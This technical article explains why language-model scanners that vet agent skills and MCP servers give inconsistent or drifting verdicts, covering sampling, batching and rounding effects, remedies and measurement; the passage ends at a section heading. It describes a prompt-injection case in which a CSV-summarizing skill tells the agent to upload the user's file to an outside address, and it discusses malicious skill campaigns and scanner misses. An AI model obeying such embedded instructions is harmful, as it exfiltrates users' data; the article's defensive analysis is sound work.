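# Nondeterministic and drifting verdicts from language-model scanners of agent tools

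## What a scanner of agent tools does and what its verdict is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. Much of what an agent can do comes from agent tools, which are functions, servers or packages of instructions written by other people that the agent loads when needed. Registries, also called hubs, list these tools for people to install. Because outsiders can submit tools, several registries check submissions with a language-model scanner, a program that has a language model review the tool and turns the answer into a verdict such as pass or block. The same files may get different verdicts in two scans an hour apart, and an unchanged tool that passed in spring may fail in autumn because the registry has moved to another model.

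Two forms of agent tool matter here, MCP servers and agent skills. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. An MCP server offers an agent a set of functions, such as reading a calendar, and describes each in ordinary language so that the model can decide when to call it. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill to be a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains metadata followed by instructions. Scripts and reference documents are optional. Anthropic explains that at startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request from the user. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent loads a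 skill's full text once it judges that the skill would help with the task.

Either way, the tool's author supplies text that the model reads. Language models follow instructions that they find in content, and they cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that summarizes CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text. The skill's last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The attack needs no program, but a user who installs the skill and asks for a summary may have their data stolen.

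Skills can also carry ordinary malicious code, and Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* points out that bundled code runs with the agent's full permissions. Attackers have used both routes. In February 2026 the security firm Koi uncovered the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. Koi's audit of 2,857 skills found 341 malicious ones, and Koc and colleagues report that the count rose to 824 as the registry grew.

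Scanners that only match known patterns do poorly on attacks like the one in the CSV skill, because there may be no dangerous command to match. The attacks in OASB, one of the test sets that Yang and colleagues used, are written in natural language. Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in OASB with fixed rules alone, and 96.8% when a language model, Qwen3.6, was added. That gap is a strong reason for a registry to accept a component whose answers vary.

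### From a folder of files to a verdict

Suppose an author submits the CSV skill to a registry that runs skill-scanner, an open-source program. Cisco's *Architecture* page describes its stages. The program first loads the folder by reading the metadata at the top of SKILL.md, listing and classifying the files, and unpacking any archives. Then it applies its fixed rules (static analysis), which match patterns and trace suspicious commands. These rules may well find nothing in the CSV skill.

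Next the program builds a prompt for the language model from the skill's contents and a summary of what the rules found. The prompt asks for findings, or suspected problems, and the model gives each one a threat category, a severity such as MEDIUM or HIGH, and an explanation. If the scan goes well, the model returns one finding for this skill, data exfiltration with a severity of HIGH. The program then removes duplicates, applies the operator's policy, which can switch off rules or override severities, and writes its report.

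The verdict depends on what the program includes in the prompt as well as how the model interprets it. The program leaves out content that exceeds its size limits. Yang and colleagues examined 66 cases in which both the rules and the model missed the attack. In 39 of them, the model had never received the skill's instructions.

Some scanners add a second review, in which a model checks the findings against the files and drops those it does not confirm. A decision rule then turns the remaining findings into a verdict, usually by testing their severity or comparing a score with a threshold. The rule gives the same verdict for the same findings, but the model may report a finding in one run and omit it in the next, or rate it HIGH in one run and MEDIUM in another. Whether such a difference changes the verdict depends on the rule.

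### Four decision rules

**skill-scanner (Cisco)** blocks a skill if any finding is HIGH or CRITICAL. According to Cisco's *Skill Scanner* page, the `is_safe` field in its output means only that the scan produced no such finding. When the rules and the model report the same problem, the program keeps the higher severity. The model can therefore add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove what the rules found. A skill that the rules alone would block stays blocked in every scan, and only the verdicts on other skills can change between runs. This holds for the setup that Yang and colleagues tested. Cisco's *FAQ* describes an optional second model pass that filters out likely false positives, and this pass could also remove a rule's finding.

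**SkillSpector (NVIDIA)** gives the model more influence over the verdict. Three model-based analyzers inspect each file for problems such as a mismatch between what a skill declares and what it does. A second model pass then reviews all findings, including those from the fixed rules, and keeps the ones it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. In 109 cases, Yang and colleagues saw SkillSpector pass a malicious skill that its fixed rules alone had blocked. According to its README, SkillSpector adds 50 points for each remaining CRITICAL finding, 25 for HIGH, 10 for MEDIUM and 5 for LOW, multiplies the sum by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts, and recommends DO NOT INSTALL from 51 points. Other versions may use other constants. With the README's constants, two HIGH findings in a skill without scripts add up to 50, one point short of a block, while the same findings in a skill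 with a script score 65.

**AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent)** scans both MCP servers and skills. A language-model agent gathers context about the project, audits the code, and then reviews its own candidate findings. The program starts from a score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding that remains. It issues no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues set their own threshold and count a score of 60 or less as a block. One HIGH or CRITICAL finding, or two MEDIUM ones, is enough for a block. A registry that set the threshold at 50 could get different verdicts from the same scores.

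**skill-vetter** is a written checklist, packaged as a skill, for a coding agent to follow. In spclaudehome's *Skill Vetter*, the agent checks where a skill comes from, reads every file against 14 red flags, assesses the permissions the skill needs, and assigns one of four risk levels. It then chooses between "safe to install", "install with caution" and "do not install". Yang and colleagues, who tested the checklist in Anthropic's Claude Code with web access and code execution disabled, counted only "do not install" as a block. The checklist has no formula for combining the steps, and they are not fully consistent. The red flags call for immediate rejection of anything that sends data to external servers, but the risk table rates skills that use APIs, which normally send such data, as MEDIUM and calls for a full code review. HIGH risk requires human approval, which is not one of the verdicts.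 The agent has to use its own judgment in such cases, anew in each scan.

The table applies these rules to a skill without executable scripts, assuming that each finding survives any second review. The scanners do not use a common grading scale, so a HIGH from one may not be equivalent to a HIGH from another.

| Scanner | One MEDIUM finding | One HIGH finding | Two HIGH findings |
|---|---|---|---|
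| skill-scanner | pass | block | block |
| SkillSpector | pass (10 points) | pass (25 points) | pass (50 points) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | pass | block | block |
| skill-vetter | agent's judgment | agent's judgment | agent's judgment |

If a model rates a single finding MEDIUM on one run and HIGH on another, the verdicts of skill-scanner and AI-Infra-Guard will therefore change, but SkillSpector's will not. SkillSpector's verdict can change between runs when a skill's total score is close to 51.

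### Why a verdict can change

An unchanged scanner can give different verdicts on identical input, which is called run-to-run variation. The most familiar cause is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing probabilities for the possible next tokens and drawing one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model takes the most likely token. Verdicts can still vary at zero because the system that runs the model processes many requests together, and small rounding differences can change which token is most likely when two are nearly tied.

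Drift is a change in verdicts on identical input after someone changes the model, prompt, rules or serving system. For example, according to the release notes in Tencent's *A.I.G*, version 4.1.13 of AI-Infra-Guard changed its scoring rules on June 11, 2026, switching security scoring to an "absolute deduction model". Scores from before and after that date may differ even if the model returned identical findings.

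Verdicts from fixed rules can drift too. One of SkillSpector's static rules looks up a skill's dependencies in OSV.dev, a live database of known vulnerabilities, and falls back on a short built-in list when the network is down. A new entry in the database can raise the score of an unchanged skill, although NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* calls static analysis "fast and deterministic". The skill-vetter checklist includes downloads, stars and reviews, which change from week to week, so two scans of the same files may not have had the same input.

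### Measuring consistency and accuracy

Imagine ten tools, five malicious and five benign, and a scanner that reviews each of them three times.

| Tool | Truth | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | malicious | block | block | block |
| C | malicious | block | pass | pass |
| D | malicious | pass | block | block |
| E | malicious | pass | pass | pass |
| F | benign | block | block | pass |
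| G | benign | pass | pass | block |
| H, I, J | benign | pass | pass | pass |

Recall is the share of malicious tools that the scanner blocks. It blocks three of five in each of the three scans, so recall is 60%. The false positive rate is the share of benign tools that it blocks, here one of five, or 20%. Precision is the share of blocked tools that are malicious, here three of four, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

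All these figures are the same in each scan, although the scanner's verdicts on four tools changed between scans. The non-unanimity rate measures this as the share of inputs that get more than one verdict over a stated number of scans. Here it is four of ten, or 40% over three scans. The flip rate is the chance that two scans of the same input give different verdicts. For C, D, F and G, two of the three possible pairs of scans disagree, and for the other tools none do, so the flip rate is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 27%.

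The flip rate and the non-unanimity rate are easy to confuse and can differ widely. If a scanner blocks a given tool with probability p and each scan is independent, two scans disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and n scans fail to be unanimous with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, the flip rate is 18%, while the non-unanimity rate is 27% over three scans and 65% over ten. A non-unanimity rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of scans.

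F1 depends on the proportion of malicious tools in the test set. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 blocked 822 of 884 malicious skills and 37 of 589 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.943. Most of the skills in that test set were malicious, but malicious skills are probably rare in public registries. An earlier survey cited in the same paper confirmed only 157 among 98,380 skills. If skill-vetter scanned that whole collection with the same error rates, it would block about 146 malicious skills and some 6,200 benign ones, and its F1 would fall below 0.05. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the benign skills in the test may be harder to classify than ordinary ones. Even so, recall and the false positive rate are safer than F1 for predicting how a scanner will perform on a registry.

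The scanner passes Tool E in the table three times out of three, and is wrong each time. ClawHub's own rule-based engine, which uses no language model, also repeats its errors. Yang and colleagues found that it blocked none of the 591 benign skills in their collection and only 66 of the 886 malicious ones, a recall of 7.4%. If the rules and files stay the same, it will miss the same 820 malicious skills on every run. False positives repeat as well. One of skill-scanner's rules reports that a skill uses the Bash command line without declaring it, even where the skill declares it, because the rule looks for an exact match of the name.

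Language models also seem to make consistent errors of this sort. In 92 of the 177 skill-vetter misses that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent recognized the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the folder contained no executable code that carried them out. Each case comes from a single run, so a few may be due to chance, but 92 errors with the same rationale look more systematic than random, and rescanning would probably do little to correct them. A registry would not notice such errors by tracking its flip rate either. It can measure consistency on any tool by scanning twice, but to measure recall and the false positive rate, someone must first establish which tools are malicious.

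## Why one input can produce two verdicts

A language model writes a scanner's findings token by token, so two scans of the same files can diverge at any token. A registry can often turn off random sampling, but it has much less control over small differences between runs in the scores used to choose each token.

### Sampling and temperature

Suppose a model reviewing the CSV skill has described the upload and must now write a severity. It first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ and a temperature T, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the formula

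pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and the program draws one token according to these probabilities.

If HIGH has a score of 2.0, MEDIUM has 1.5, and all other tokens are negligible, the probability of HIGH at T = 1 is e² / (e² + e¹·⁵) = 7.39 / 11.87, or 62%. Lower temperatures widen the gap between the scores, which makes HIGH more likely.

| Temperature | Probability of HIGH | Chance that two scans disagree |
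|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 49% |
| 1 | 62% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero, the sampling formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score instead. If the scores are the same in each scan, the program chooses the same tokens and produces the same text and verdict.

Some programs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws. Rinberg and colleagues describe one common method, in which the program draws a number u between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities token by token, and picks the first token at which the total exceeds u. If u is 0.620 and HIGH has a probability of 0.622, the program picks HIGH. But if the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.50 to 0.48, the probability of HIGH falls to 0.618, and the same seed gives MEDIUM. Both a seed and a temperature of zero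 therefore rely on the scores staying the same to repeat a verdict.

### Rounding and the order of addition

In practice the scores do change, because computers round and the result depends on the order in which they add. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with two sums:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

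The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. An ordinary floating-point number keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 gives 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 then leaves 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. Less extreme values can also produce this effect. The lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

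Language models usually run in low-precision number formats. A common one, bfloat16, holds between two and three significant decimal digits, and its available values near 12 are 0.0625 apart. If adding the same numbers in one order gives HIGH a score of 12.0625 and MEDIUM a score of 12, and adding them in another order swaps the two scores, a scanner at temperature zero will write HIGH in one scan and MEDIUM in the other.

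### How other people's requests change the order

According to an older explanation, the order of addition can change even when the input does not because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once. If each thread adds its part to a shared total whenever it finishes, the order depends on chance. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this plays no part when a language model generates text, because the GPU programs involved, known as kernels, do not add numbers that way. As a test, the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit.

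The lab traces the variation to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together to use the GPU efficiently. The batch size rises and falls with the load, and kernels adapt to it. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a kernel that has to add a, b, c and d for one request. If the request is alone, the GPU has idle cores, so the kernel splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can handle whole requests, so it adds a, b, c and d one after another. The same numbers may then round to a different total.

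The server is deterministic in the narrow sense that the same batch of requests always gives the same outputs. But a registry controls only its own request, and the rest of the batch depends on who else is using the server at that moment.

An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports this account. They ran each text through a small model twice on its own and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always produced the same top token, but batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 positions. If thread timing were the cause, the solo runs should sometimes have differed too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still lists thread scheduling among the causes, but its experiments batched each test prompt with other prompts, so the results do not isolate the effect of scheduling.

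The effect on long texts is large. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions. The most common appeared only 78 times, so more than nine in ten pairs of runs must have differed somewhere. All the completions matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

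Rounding differences this small can change the token only when the leading candidates are nearly tied. All 62 changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models of different sizes on mathematics and coding tasks and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 12% of the replacements came from outside the top eight.

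Above temperature zero, rounding shifts the probabilities from which the model samples. Fu and colleagues measured these shifts on four types of accelerator and found them sizeable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula. If the gap between two scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but 99% becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues expect a substantial effect on sampled text, but the effect on a scanner's verdict is probably minor, because a shift of two or three points adds little to the randomness of sampling.

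### Hardware, number formats and expert routing

Besides batch size, hardware and kernels can change the arithmetic. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number of GPUs and their version also change a model's responses. A model spread over several GPUs combines partial sums from all of them, so changing the number of GPUs changes how those sums are grouped. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, compared two settings of the same attention kernel that should be mathematically equivalent, and the results differed in 31 of 32 cases. Such changes count as drift if a provider moves to new GPUs or updates its kernels, but look like run-to-run variation if it spreads requests over a mixed fleet. A customer may be unable to tell which has happened.

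The number format strongly affects how many tokens change. Using the same small model, GPU and 32,640 positions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in bfloat16, 45 in the finer float16 format, and none in float32. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits than any of these formats, often eight, after dividing them by a scale so that they fit. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit schemes compute a single scale for the whole batch. An unusually large value in another user's request then changes how the program rounds the scanner's numbers, even if the order of addition stays fixed.

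Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Two experts can be nearly tied, just as two tokens can, and a rounding difference may then send the token through different weights, a much larger change than the rounding difference itself. Hydari and Iqbal cite the load on the experts as another source of variation. Xin and colleagues report that SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, by default also chooses the kernel configuration for the expert layers based on the number of tokens in the batch.

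All this makes variation hard to test for. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, for texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. These lengths are specific to one model on one GPU, but a registry that checks its scanner by rescanning a single skill could happen to pick a length that shows no variation and wrongly conclude that the scanner is deterministic. Rescanning skills of many lengths, at busy and quiet times, would be a better test.

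### From one token to a different verdict

Once a token has changed, it becomes part of the model's input for the next one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. Chu and colleagues compared the internal state that the same model stores for earlier tokens in a batched run and a reference run. The differences stayed small and flat until the first changed token, then jumped more than fortyfold.

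Two scans of the CSV skill might diverge at a single adjective. In one run, the model calls the upload "undisclosed", concludes that the user has not agreed to it, and reports data exfiltration as HIGH. In the other, it calls the upload "documented", because SKILL.md does mention a validation step, then describes a badly explained feature and rates it MEDIUM. Under skill-scanner's rule, that change in severity alone turns a block into a pass. With the constants in SkillSpector's README, a skill without scripts that has one HIGH and two MEDIUM findings scores 45 and passes, but if one MEDIUM becomes HIGH, it scores 60 and fails.

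This can happen even when the severity token itself is not close to a tie, because the preceding argument may have made HIGH almost certain in one run and MEDIUM almost certain in the other. Longer reasoning gives the runs more chances to diverge before the verdict. If each token had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, the low end of the range that Chu and colleagues measured, a 10-token answer would change in 3% of runs and a 500-token answer in 78%. This is only a rough guide, because near-ties cluster in particular places. A changed token can also break the answer's format, and the scanner may then retry the call or fall back on a default, as Hydari and Iqbal note for agents in general.

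However, most changes in an output's wording do not change its conclusion. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Only about one in 25 or 30 changed texts came with a changed answer. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% throughout, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the changed answers. A scanner's verdict resembles the final answer more than the text, so a change rate of one or two percent seems plausible for clear cases. The rate could well be higher for borderline skills, because two defensible readings of a suspicious upload may lead to different severities, whereas different lines of reasoning about a mathematics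 problem tend to reach its one correct answer.

Scanners that call a model several times have more chances to diverge. If each call had an independent 2% chance of changing in a way that matters, about 8% of scans with four calls would be affected, and about 18% of those with ten. The calls are usually not independent, because later prompts contain earlier answers. If SkillSpector's first pass words a finding differently, its second pass receives a different input, and even a deterministic model could then assess the finding differently. A small change can also push a finding across the second pass's confidence cutoff. Results from an agent such as the one in AI-Infra-Guard can vary even more, because a changed token may lead it to open a different file and base its findings on different evidence.

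A review pass can also reduce variation. If the first model reports a weak finding in only some runs and the reviewer always rejects it, the verdict is the same in every run. The effect of extra calls on a given scanner's stability therefore has to be measured.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make every kernel batch-invariant, so that it adds in the same order at all batch sizes. In the four-number example, the kernel would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the sum adds work with no benefit. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of such kernels, and SGLang's deterministic mode builds on them, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode.

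Published figures for the slowdown range from modest to prohibitive, partly because they measure different things.

| Measured by | Setup | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 55 seconds instead of 26; 42 with a better attention kernel |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, large offline jobs | 24–36% lower throughput |
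| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests | 56% lower throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | three large models, several workloads | up to 74% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang and vLLM, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token |

A 36% drop in throughput means a job takes about 1.6 times as long, which agrees with the lab's better result, and a 74% drop means it takes nearly four times as long. The highest ratios that Xin and colleagues report come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Speed also depends on the software version. In the same tests, SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on a 2026 version as on the older one that Gond and colleagues used. A registry should therefore measure the slowdown on its own setup before it rules the method out.

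Newer work has reduced the slowdown. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that govern this choice before the server starts, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency per token. Zhao and colleagues keep the standard kernels but process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, and 32.6 with this padding. The model developer DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it wrote its own batch-invariant kernels "with minimal performance overhead". Float32 arithmetic, a cruder option, eliminated all token changes in the test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, but required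 roughly twice the memory and computation.

Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which lets the variation occur and then corrects it. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way but holds them back. A verifier then runs the same model over those tokens in a batch of constant size, so that the order of addition never changes. The server releases the tokens that match the verifier's, up to the first mismatch. There it keeps the verifier's token, discards everything after it, and resumes generating. It also replaces the stored internal state with the verifier's version, because small errors left there could change later tokens.

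LLM-42 lets a server's customers ask for determinism on individual requests, and only those requests need verification. When 2% of requests asked for it, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. The method suits a large shared service better than a registry's own server, where every request is a scan and needs verification. Xin and colleagues reran LLM-42 on a newer version of SGLang and found that, with every request verified, its median response time was about four to five times Detent's. The LLM-42 prototype also cannot share stored work between requests that begin with the same text, and a scanner typically begins every request with the same long instructions. Chu and colleagues reduce the work by verifying only tokens where the top two scores are close. This restored identical outputs on Llama-3.1-8B with checks on 19% of tokens, but a reasoning model needed checks on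 half of its tokens.

A third approach changes the model so that near-ties become rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models with an added penalty, max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches the margin m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding shifts they saw, because the top score might fall by one such shift while the second rises by another. On mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between solo and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%.

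That is still far from deterministic, and accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but removed fewer changes. The benefit did not carry over to other kinds of text, and all the trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the larger models that scanners use. The penalty also trains the model to favor more strongly whichever token it already ranks first, right or wrong, so a scanner trained this way could become more consistent by missing the same malicious skill every time.

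### What a customer of a hosted model can do

Most of these remedies need control over the server or the model's weights. A registry that buys access to a hosted model can set the temperature to zero and fix a seed if the provider offers these settings. This is worth doing because it removes the deliberate randomness, but it does not remove the effects of batching. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually cannot remove those effects in a managed service. Batch-invariant kernels, padding and verification are available only if the provider runs them and lets customers request them. Margin training needs a custom training objective, which ordinary fine-tuning services may not support.

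The registry can reduce variation on its side by sending exactly the same prompt each time, with saved copies of any web pages or database entries the scanner consults, and by avoiding model calls that add little. If the provider returns token probabilities, the registry can also see how close a decision was. Fu and colleagues suggest using these probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive an output is to rounding. A severity of HIGH with a probability of 0.55 is an obvious candidate for a second scan or human review. A probability of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, because the model may have branched earlier, in its reasoning.

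The alternative is for the registry to run a model with downloadable weights on its own GPUs in a deterministic mode. The Qwen3.6 model that Yang and colleagues paired with skill-scanner is one such model. The slowdown may be easier to accept than in a chat service, since someone who submits a skill can usually wait another minute for the result. The registry would still have to keep the weights, software, GPU type and number of GPUs the same. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, guarantee identical outputs only under these conditions.

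## Experiments that scan the same tool again

Yang and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in four scanners by running each three times on 1,477 skills from seven datasets. All four used Qwen3.6 on the researchers' own server. Each scanner ran at its default temperature, or at the server's default if the scanner had none. Two of the datasets come from public registries. The other five are synthetic, and their makers wrote attacks or inserted them into ordinary skills, then added benign skills for comparison.

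The table gives the non-unanimity rate, which here means the share of skills whose verdicts differed across the three runs. The last row is an average weighted by dataset size.

| Dataset | Skills | skill-scanner | skill-vetter | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild (registries) | 129 | 16.3% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 64.3% |
| MalSkillBench (registries) | 167 | 2.4% | 10.2% | 42.2% | 31.9% |
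| MalSkillBench (synthetic) | 300 | 6.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| OASB | 161 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 34.8% | 11.2% |
| SkillBench-1650 | 300 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| SkillTrustBench | 300 | 4.3% | 5.4% | 20.5% | 22.1% |
| Skill-Inject | 120 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| All seven | 1,477 | 5% | 9% | 27% | 25% |

AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between scans for 64.3% of the skills in MalWild, or about 83 of 129. Only 34 of the 129 skills are benign, so at least 49 of those 83 must be malicious. AI-Infra-Guard therefore blocked more than half of the dataset's 95 real attacks in some scans but passed them in others. By the same reasoning, SkillSpector did so with at least 40 of them.

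MalWild makes up less than a tenth of the skills in the test, and it is unusually hard because even its benign skills look suspicious. The researchers who compiled it had labeled all of its skills malicious, and Yang and colleagues reclassified 34 as benign after reviewing the skills by hand. The weighted averages are a better guide to the whole test, but they too depend on a mix of skills that no registry is likely to receive.

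### Converting between numbers of runs

With three runs, the flip rate is always two-thirds of the non-unanimity rate, as in the earlier example with ten tools. On MalWild, the flip rate is 43% for AI-Infra-Guard, 38% for SkillSpector, 22% for skill-vetter and 11% for skill-scanner.

If a scanner blocks a skill with probability q in each independent run, the chance that three runs disagree is 3q(1 − q), which peaks at 75% when q is one half. AI-Infra-Guard's three-run rate of 64.3% is not far below that maximum. It implies that about 86% of the skills in MalWild (64.3 / 75) have uncertain verdicts if each of those verdicts is a coin toss, and a larger share if some are less evenly balanced. With only 129 skills, this estimate could be off by several points.

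For more than three runs there is no fixed ratio, and the non-unanimity rate keeps rising as the runs accumulate.

| Chance of a block in each run | Flip rate | Not unanimous over 3 runs | Over 5 runs | Over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |

How fast the share of skills with more than one verdict rises with repeated runs depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the skills. Suppose that in one collection, a fifth of the skills have a 50% chance of a block on each run and the rest always get the same verdict. In another, every skill has a 5.3% chance of a block. Both collections have a flip rate of 10% and a three-run rate of 15%, so three runs cannot distinguish them. Over ten runs, however, about 20% of the skills in the first collection and 42% of those in the second would get more than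 one verdict.

Comparing rates from different numbers of runs is therefore misleading. Citing Cisco's documentation and an independent comparison, Yang and colleagues report that skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero. That is almost three times the 5% in the table above, partly because of the two extra runs. Five verdicts that are not unanimous split either four to one, in which case 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, or three to two, in which case 6 do. The 14% thus corresponds to a flip rate between 5.6% and 8.4%, and to a three-run rate between 8.4% and 12.6%.

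The two tests may have used different skills, models and versions of skill-scanner, so the remaining gap does not mean that a temperature of zero makes the scanner less consistent. Cisco's figure is still more informative about causes, because with random sampling switched off, the changes must have come from something else, most likely the numerical effects of batching.

### Why F1 hides the changes

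Accuracy scores showed little of this inconsistency. Yang and colleagues calculated F1 in every run for each of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset, and its standard deviation across runs was 0.02 or less in 23 of them. For example, AI-Infra-Guard gave mixed verdicts on 31.9% of the skills that MalSkillBench took from registries, but its F1 across all of them was 0.891, with a standard deviation of 0.011.

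F1 stays stable because most of the changes cancel out. A three-run rate of 31.9% means two runs disagree on about 36 of the 167 skills. A skill that changes between two identical runs is as likely to go from block to pass as from pass to block. If the skills change independently, the typical net change is about the square root of the number of changes, here 6. So perhaps 21 skills go one way and 15 the other, which changes the total number of blocked skills by only 6.

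Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counted how many verdicts changed in each direction in an experiment outside tool scanning. A language model judged which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts, using the same answers in every run. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved only from 52.8 to 54.0.

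Averaging helps people who compare scanners, but not a skill's author or the user who installs it, because they depend on a single verdict. A stable average also does not settle close rankings. In Yorke's three runs, shifts of about a point moved one model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th among 28 models.

Sometimes the average changes as well. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on MalWild averaged 0.729 over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.061. The paper's main evaluation, which ran each scanner once, had reported 0.793. The swing was larger when Yang and colleagues tested a version of skill-vetter with extra instructions, using the model DeepSeek-V4, on 154 malicious skills from another benchmark. Over three identical runs, it missed 65 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 22. If each skill's verdict varied independently, the standard deviation could hardly exceed 6, which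 is what 154 coin tosses would give.

Something must therefore have shifted many verdicts together in at least one of those runs. Failed scans are one possible cause, because Yang and colleagues excluded scans that returned no valid verdict, and the number of failures may have differed between runs. A registry would notice this kind of fault more easily than ordinary flips, because it would change the daily share of blocked skills.

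### Why some scanners and datasets vary more

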